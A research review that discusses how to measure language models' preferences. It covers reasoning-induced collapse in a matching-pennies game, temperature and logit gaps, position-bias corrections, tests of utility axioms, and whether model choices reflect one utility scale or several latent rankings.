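*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. The models played matching pennies, a game in which one player, called Row, does better when the two players' actions match, and the other does better when they differ. Foster varied the prize Row gets when both players choose an action called Top. In equilibrium, Row should choose Top half the time however large this prize is, because the opponent could exploit any other mix. The next table shows how often three open-weight models chose Top as Row when the prize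 for matching on Top was twice as large as the prize for matching on the other action.

| Model | Replying with a letter only | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 99.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 54% | 96% |

Without reasoning, Gemma chose Top every time when the prompt listed it first and never when the prompt listed it second. Its overall rate of 50% matches equilibrium play only because the two orders average out. After reasoning, it chose Top almost every time in either order, and its answer depended on the prize instead. In both modes, its answers to any one prompt were nearly unanimous.

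The reasoning often included the correct equilibrium. Foster read 16 of Gemma's replies, and all of them gave the right mixture and then a single action. One reply said that in equilibrium the model would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

A second task, with no opponent or prizes, asked models to choose between letters with stated probabilities. With reasoning on, Qwen and Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies to unequal probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same in 960 replies each, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter only 6 times in 960. Qwen's average error was 9 percentage points without reasoning and 18 with it. Without reasoning, it gave a letter with a stated probability of 25% in about 21% of replies and one with a stated probability of 33% in about 31%, but it gave a letter with a stated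 probability of 1% in 18%. Collapse onto one answer is therefore common among post-trained models, but it depends on the model and on whether it reasons first.

Foster also varied the temperature for the letter-only replies. At six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, Gemma chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 answers to questions with unequal probabilities. At T = 2, a fifth of its replies in this task were invalid, and Foster dropped that setting. If the logit gap was the same for every question, the lack of exceptions in the 3,840 answers at T = 1.5 implies a gap of more than about 10 nats. Raising the temperature therefore made many of Gemma's replies invalid before it gave a usable measurement.

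### Telling a strong preference from sharpening

In Buchanan and Foster's model, the logit gap between two options is their difference in utility multiplied by κ, the number of nats per unit of utility. A model can give the same answer every time because the difference in utility is large or because κ is large, and changing the temperature can't show which. If post-training sharpens all choices, it behaves roughly like an increase in κ.

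One way to distinguish general sharpening from a task-specific change is to compare the base and post-trained models on several questions. Suppose, for illustration, that a base model favours the poem over the sorting by 0.3 nats, and favours one of two arbitrary letters by the same amount. If both gaps are 6 nats after post-training, general sharpening is enough to explain the unanimous choice of the poem. If the gap is 6 nats for the poem but 0.5 for the letters, post-training has had an effect specific to the tasks. A preference that post-training created would still be a preference, and the comparison shows only whether it is stronger than general sharpening would produce. The comparison also requires a prompt that works for both versions and access to the base model, which Jang and colleagues could not get for the leading models.

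A simpler check is to offer a model two nearly identical options. If it always picks one list of fifty names to sort over another list just like it, its unanimity on other questions is little evidence of a strong preference. In Foster's game, the two actions are worth exactly the same to Row at one setting of the prize. After reasoning, Gemma picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 replies, and the three commercial models each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. The replies to each prompt were therefore nearly unanimous, even though neither action was better.

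Graded trade-offs also measure the strength of a preference, in units other than nats. Suppose a model always prefers writing the poem to sorting fifty names, and the researcher shortens the list until the model switches. A switch at 45 names suggests a slight preference, while a model that still picks the poem over sorting three names has a strong one. The two utilities are equal at the switching point, so κ doesn't affect it. Sharpening makes this point easier to find, because the model's answers go from one extreme to the other over a narrow range of list lengths. If longer lists are always less attractive, halving the range after each answer finds the switch among fifty possible lengths in about six questions.

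Rewording the question shows whether a unanimous answer depends on details of the prompt. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys in the role of various people. In 57 of 100 combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. The average entropy of the answers was 0.15 nats at T = 1, and raising the temperature to 1.5 added only 0.07 nats. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing of the prompt added 0.42 nats, so much of the consistency depended on using one version of the prompt. Varying only spaces, punctuation and the prompt's opening words added almost nothing.

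Foster's experiments suggest another test, in which the model gets a random number generator and decides whether to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used the tool almost every time and came close to the requested shares. Claude Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 to 2.1 percentage points. In the game, Gemma used the tool in 98% of decisions when the two actions were worth the same to Row, but in only 7% when the prize for Top was larger. If a model draws a random number for some choices and not for others, it may be indifferent in the cases where it draws one. The test wouldn't work on every model, since Claude Haiku drew a number in nearly every game whatever the prizes. Games also give players a reason to be unpredictable, which most preference questions don't.

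### Asking the model for its own probabilities

A researcher can also skip the sampling and ask the model how likely it is to choose each option. This takes one call and needs no access to temperature or token probabilities. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe distributions it couldn't sample from. The average distance from the target was 0.03 when they asked for the probabilities or for a list of 20 answers in the requested proportions, but at least 0.43 with each of the eight prompts they tried that asked for one answer at a time.

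That test was easy because the prompt stated the distribution. The Pew surveys were harder because the prompt didn't include people's answers. When asked once for the distribution of Americans' answers, the model gave distributions that were an average distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 when it gave 100 answers in the roles of different people. Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to the real results than the role-played answers were, at 0.34 against 0.49.

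Neither result shows that a model can report its own preferences. In the first test it restated an instruction, and in the second it described other people. The large differences between the model's descriptions and its behavior in these experiments also give a reason for doubt. If a model gives 70/30 odds and then chooses A every time, it has not reported its choice distribution. The stated odds might reflect a weaker leaning that sharpening hides, or they might just sound reasonable. Descriptions of survey answers can be checked against real results, but there is no such record of what a model "really" prefers.

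Stated probabilities could still be useful if they predict the model's choices. A researcher could ask for them across a graded series of trade-offs and check whether the stated probability reaches 50% near the point where the model's choices switch. If it does, the probabilities stated at other points become more credible as a measure of preference strength.

Asking for many choices in one reply doesn't give independent samples. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lists of 20 came out in nearly the same order every time, with heads and tails alternating for a fair coin. When asked for a list of one, the model went back to giving a single answer. Choices also aren't independent when a model can see its earlier ones. In Foster's experiment, Gemma made ten decisions in a row with a stated probability of one half, and all 48 of its sequences contained exactly five of each letter. With independent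 draws, only about a quarter of sequences would split evenly.

### What current interfaces allow

Researchers can no longer vary the temperature of the strongest commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can set the temperature or read log-probabilities only with reasoning effort at "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so researchers can study their letter-only answers in more detail, but Foster's results show that the same model may choose differently once it reasons.

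Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for both models, and reasoning is always on. The interface also returns an error if a developer writes the start of the model's reply, so researchers can't put "My answer is" before the label. Amazon, which sells access to the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, lists that model's temperature as fixed at 1.0, so researchers at least know the temperature used for those samples. Foster ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at T = 1, but that doesn't show whether the model accepts other values.

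Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering the options is the only practical correction for option bias when a commercial model returns only text. Open-weight models don't have these limits. Foster ran Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron on local hardware with full control of the temperature and no truncation. Running a model locally also gives access to every logit.

For a closed model that always reasons, a researcher can still count choices over many fresh conversations. These counts estimate how often the model makes each choice, averaged over its reasoning traces, without the researcher having to read them. If the counts are unanimous, the researcher can use graded trade-offs and pairs of equal options, because neither requires control of the temperature.

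## How can a preference be told apart from order effects and sampling noise?

A model may pick one option more often than another partly because of where the option appeared. Many language models favour the first or second position in a list, or a particular label, whatever the options are. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means asking every question in both orders. How well it works depends on the temperature and on how the researcher combines the two sets of answers.

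### Combining the two orders

Suppose a model has a 0.3-nat preference for writing the poem over sorting the names, and whichever task comes first gains 0.8 nats. The log-odds in favour of the poem are then 1.1 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The table shows the results for one-token answers. The last column multiplies the log-odds of the average share by T, which would give the true preference of 0.3 nats if there were no position bias.

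| Temperature | Poem's share when first | Poem's share when second | Average share | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 nats |
| 0.25 | 99% | 12% | 55% | 0.05 nats |
| 0.5 | 90% | 27% | 58% | 0.17 nats |
| 1 | 75% | 38% | 56% | 0.26 nats |
| 2 | 63% | 44% | 54% | 0.29 nats |

Under greedy decoding, or near T = 0, the model picks whichever task comes first if its position bias is larger than the preference gap between the tasks. Each task then wins in one order, so a counterbalanced comparison records a false tie. If the bias is smaller than the gap, the same task wins in both orders and the result is unanimous. With a bias of 0.8 nats, a gap of 0.7 nats would look like indifference and a gap of 0.9 nats like an absolute preference.

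At T = 1, the average of 56% correctly favours the poem but understates the gap. As the temperature rises, the poem's average share climbs from 50% to a peak of about 58% and then falls, so raising the temperature can make a preference look stronger. Without a position bias, the share would fall steadily towards 50%.

Averaging the log-odds instead of the shares solves the problem, since (1.1 − 0.5)/2 is 0.3. At T = 0.5 the log-odds are 2.2 and −1.0, which average 0.6, and multiplying by T gives 0.3 again. *DIAL* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' writing, proves that averaging log-odds removes the order term, while averaging probabilities keeps the direction of each preference but pulls the probability towards 50%. The averaged probabilities also no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, although over a limited range they may resemble a rescaled one. In the Utility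 Engineering study, Mazeika and colleagues pooled the counts from both orders, so their fitted gaps may be too small wherever position mattered.

A researcher who has only answer counts can estimate the log-odds separately for each order and average them, but this fails if the answers in either order are unanimous. Fitting one curve to all the comparisons, with a term for position, is more robust.

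For lists of more than two options, the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a correction that needs only as many prompts as there are options. The researcher rotates the list so that every option occupies every position once, then averages each option's log-probability over the rotations. Most options keep the same neighbours when the list is rotated, and those neighbours may also affect the answer. The method therefore sorts the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the result doesn't depend on their original order, but sorting doesn't remove any effect of the neighbours.

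### The assumption behind the correction

These corrections assume the bias is additive, meaning that an option's logit is the sum of one number for the option and another for its position. A single swap can't test this, because any two log-odds can be written as a gap plus or minus a bias. Suppose the true gap is 0.3 nats in the poem's favor, and coming first adds 1.2 nats to the poem's logit but only 0.4 to the sorting's. The log-odds for the poem are then 1.5 when it comes first and −0.1 when it comes second. Their average is 0.7, more than twice the true gap.

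Comparing many pairs partly tests whether the bias is constant. Buchanan and Foster found that it varied. In Qwen3 8B, the average bias was 0.30 nats towards the first portfolio on the menus chosen for their main analysis, but 0.97 nats towards the second on randomly chosen menus. A researcher therefore can't measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere. Swapping the order of each pair still works if the bias differs between pairs, provided it is equally large in both orders of the same pair.

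The bias also differs between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated it for three models that compared summaries, where a negative number means a bias towards the second summary. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku picked the same position in both orders for 795 pairs, and in 794 of them it picked the second.

If the first option is always labeled "A", position and label are confounded. Swapping the options removes both biases together, which is enough for measuring a preference. To find out which bias is responsible, a researcher can vary the labels separately. Buchanan and Foster tried random tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the letters.

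Seven open-weight models sometimes chose the same position in both orders, which means that position and not content settled the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal utility under the fitted model. The average gap after correcting for position was 6.1, 4.2 and 1.8 nats, respectively. The 14% figure contradicts the paper's main text, which describes position bias as harmless because it matters only for identical portfolios.

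When four models explained their reasoning before choosing, the average size of the bias rose from 0.17–0.72 nats to 1.1–2.6 nats. The number of nats per unit of utility (κ) also rose, but by a smaller factor in every model, so general sharpening doesn't fully explain the increase.

### What held and what failed in twelve models

Position bias is one way choices can depend on something irrelevant. Buchanan and Foster tested for others by checking whether the choices of twelve models met standard conditions for having a utility function. The table covers every condition except completeness, which is the share of valid answers. A score of 1 means the model met the condition perfectly.

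| Condition | What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Favour a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favour x over z if it favours x over y and y over z | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Identical options | Choose equally often between two copies of a portfolio | 0.000 | 0.836 |
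| Added inferior option | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score. The other eleven models scored at least 0.957, which the paper's text wrongly gives as the minimum for all twelve. All these tests used choices corrected for position, except the identical-options test, which is meant to reveal position bias.

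When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. A model that picks the same label 95% of the time would score 0.1, so these nine almost always picked the same label. No model was fully stable when an inferior option was added. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest stability score, equivalent to a shift of about 2.7 nats in the log-odds between the original two portfolios. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, equivalent to about 0.16 nats.

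Large logit gaps lower these last two scores. A unit of utility corresponds to 1.48 nats in Gemma and 0.039 in Llama, so the shifts are roughly 1.8 and 4.2 units. Llama's preferences moved more by that measure, yet its score is higher because all its logit gaps are small.

Across the tests, the direction of a preference is fairly stable, but its strength is not. If how strongly a model prefers one option to another depends on which other options are offered, a utility scale fitted to pairs may not predict how often the model picks each option from a longer list.

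### One noisy scale or several orderings?

Even after correcting for order, a model's choices are not perfectly consistent. On one view, the remaining inconsistencies are noise around a single utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues take this view when they fit one Thurstone model to all of a model's choices, and the low rate of cycles in the largest models they tested supports it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found further support in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, where they fitted a separate Thurstone model for each combination of seven language models and four topics. With both orders at T = 0, the fitted scales predicted the direction of 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 combinations.

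*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* challenges the single scale. The study starts from a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, then

P(x ≻ z) ≥ max( P(x ≻ y), P(y ≻ z) )

The rule follows if every option has a fixed utility and the noise has the same distribution for all of them, because the gap between x and z is then at least as large as either of the two gaps within it. Real data will occasionally break the rule by chance, so the researchers estimated how often noise alone would break it. They calculated each item's average win rate, then fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' win rates into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape that never fell. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets from it and measured the violations in each.

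They applied this test to seven open-weight models and four collections of 50 items. In nearly every combination of model and collection, the real choices broke the rule by more than the noise-only model allowed. When they repeated the test with the wording and order of the prompt held fixed, the excess appeared in all 28 combinations, with a typical size between 0.02 and 9 percentage points. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

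The study's explanation is that a model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy equally often. It then picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each two thirds of the time. These choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. The researchers fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, with some choices made by a coin flip, and tested it on pairs left out of the fitting. In most cases, the mixture predicted those pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, so the improvement was not just overfitting.

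The rankings need not represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also behaved as if it had several rankings when asked a factual question, which of two cities had the larger population. Two of those rankings, used for 41% of choices, put Denver third among the 50 cities, while the most common one put it 41st.

### Replies from the single-scale view

The noise-only model is stricter than the Thurstone model used in practice, which gives each option its own variance. With unequal variances, a language model can break the rule even with a single scale and no switching. Suppose three options have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 4, 0.1 and 0.1. The language model would pick the second over the third 99% of the time but the first over the third only 84% of the time. Unequal variances can't produce a cycle, however, so they don't explain the GPT-OSS example.

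Position bias can produce a preference cycle. Suppose z is better than y by 0.5 nats, y is better than x by 0.5 nats, and being listed first adds 0.8. If the researcher always lists x before y, y before z and x before z, then x beats y by 0.3 nats, y beats z by 0.3, and z beats x by 0.2. The latent-orderings study held the order fixed in its control, which does not remove this source of cycles. Pooling both orders removes cycles caused by a constant bias, but the noise-only model usually failed on the pooled data too, so position bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

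The mixture doesn't explain the violations in eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas. In those cases, the fitted mixture put essentially all its weight on one ranking and the noise-only model also failed, so something other than switching between rankings must have caused the violations. The researchers also acknowledge that their data can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred. For models that reason before answering, one check would be whether replies with similar reasoning follow the same ranking.

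Neither side has a complete account. A single scale predicts the direction of most choices, which is enough for many purposes, but independent, identically distributed noise doesn't explain all the exceptions. Predicting choices accurately also doesn't establish that the ranking affects a model's other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes they had ranked high or low as rewards for good writing, and judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

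### Order that appears only in the average

Too few samples can also produce cycles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ruled this out by reading the probabilities of the first token directly. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, which make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders for each pair, each model had 12 sets of 21 choices, or 60 sets across the five models.

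They tested each set against three descriptions of a consistent chooser:

| Description | Sets that fit |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least nine times in ten in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for ten of the 36 sets and six of the eight. If a coin flip decided the direction of each pair, only about one set in 416 would fit a single ranking, so 36 is far more than chance would produce.

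An order effect can produce a ranking even when the model has no preference. A model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking if the researcher lists the categories in a fixed sequence, and reversing the order will reverse the ranking. Grok 4.1 Fast came close to this at one level of severity, where swapping the options moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad and nearly reversed the rest of the ranking. Across all the models, swapping the options changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. Some of these changes may be small, since a case counts even if only two nearly tied categories trade places.

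Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. The averages for four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the ranking from the averages matched none of the individual sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages fitted a mixture, but none of its 12 sets did.

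Averaging two sets of comparisons can produce a ranking that neither set contains. In a hypothetical first set, a model picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and z over x 60%. In the second, it picks y over x 60% of the time, z over y 60% and x over z 90%. Both sets are cycles, and they run in opposite directions. Averaging them gives 65% each for x over y, y over z and x over z, which ranks x first, y second and z third.

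Supporters of the single-scale view can also argue here that averaging over the two orders, a standard way to cancel position bias, may uncover a ranking that the bias had hidden. Averaging over levels of severity is harder to defend because it combines answers to different questions. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their result doesn't show how much of the ranking came from each. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders within each level of severity, and then testing each level, would distinguish the two effects.

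Wasson and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea of several latent rankings, since fewer sets fitted a mixture of rankings than fitted a single ranking. However, the latent-orderings study used different models and questions, and it tested only whether a mixture predicted choices better, whereas Wasson and colleagues required the probabilities to fit a mixture exactly.

### Which tests depend on temperature

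Temperature can't reverse a one-token preference under a fixed prompt. So if the researcher knows the exact probabilities, tests that use only the direction of each preference give the same result at any temperature above zero.

| Test | Effect of raising the temperature |
|---|---|
| Dominance, continuity, transitivity | None |
| One ranking, followed at least half the time | None |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Changes the size of a violation but not whether there is one |
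| One ranking, followed at least nine times in ten | Harder to pass |
| Identical options, added inferior option | Score rises towards 1 |
| Mixture of rankings | Always passes at a high enough temperature |

If a model favours one of two identical options by 2 nats, its score on that test is 0.04 at T = 0.5, 0.24 at T = 1 and 0.76 at T = 4, even though the bias is the same.

The mixture test depends on temperature because, for any three options, a mixture of rankings requires

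P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

In the cycle caused by position bias, the left side is 0.70 at T = 1, which passes, and 1.79 at T = 0.1, which fails. The same logits can therefore look like a mixture of rankings at one temperature but not at another.

In the results on moral violations, the figure of 36 sets would be the same at any temperature above zero, but the figures of eight and 13 apply only at T = 1. At a low enough temperature, all 36 sets with a single ranking would pass the nine-in-ten test, barring exact ties. At a high enough temperature, all 60 sets would fit a mixture.

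When choices are sampled, even the tests of direction become less reliable as temperature rises. If one option leads by 1 nat, ten samples will put the other option ahead about 3% of the time at T = 1 and 24% at T = 4. Each such error can make a consistent set of choices look like a cycle. A researcher who finds cycles in sampled data can resample the pairs involved. Cycles caused by sampling noise will tend to disappear as the samples accumulate, while those in the model's own probabilities will remain.
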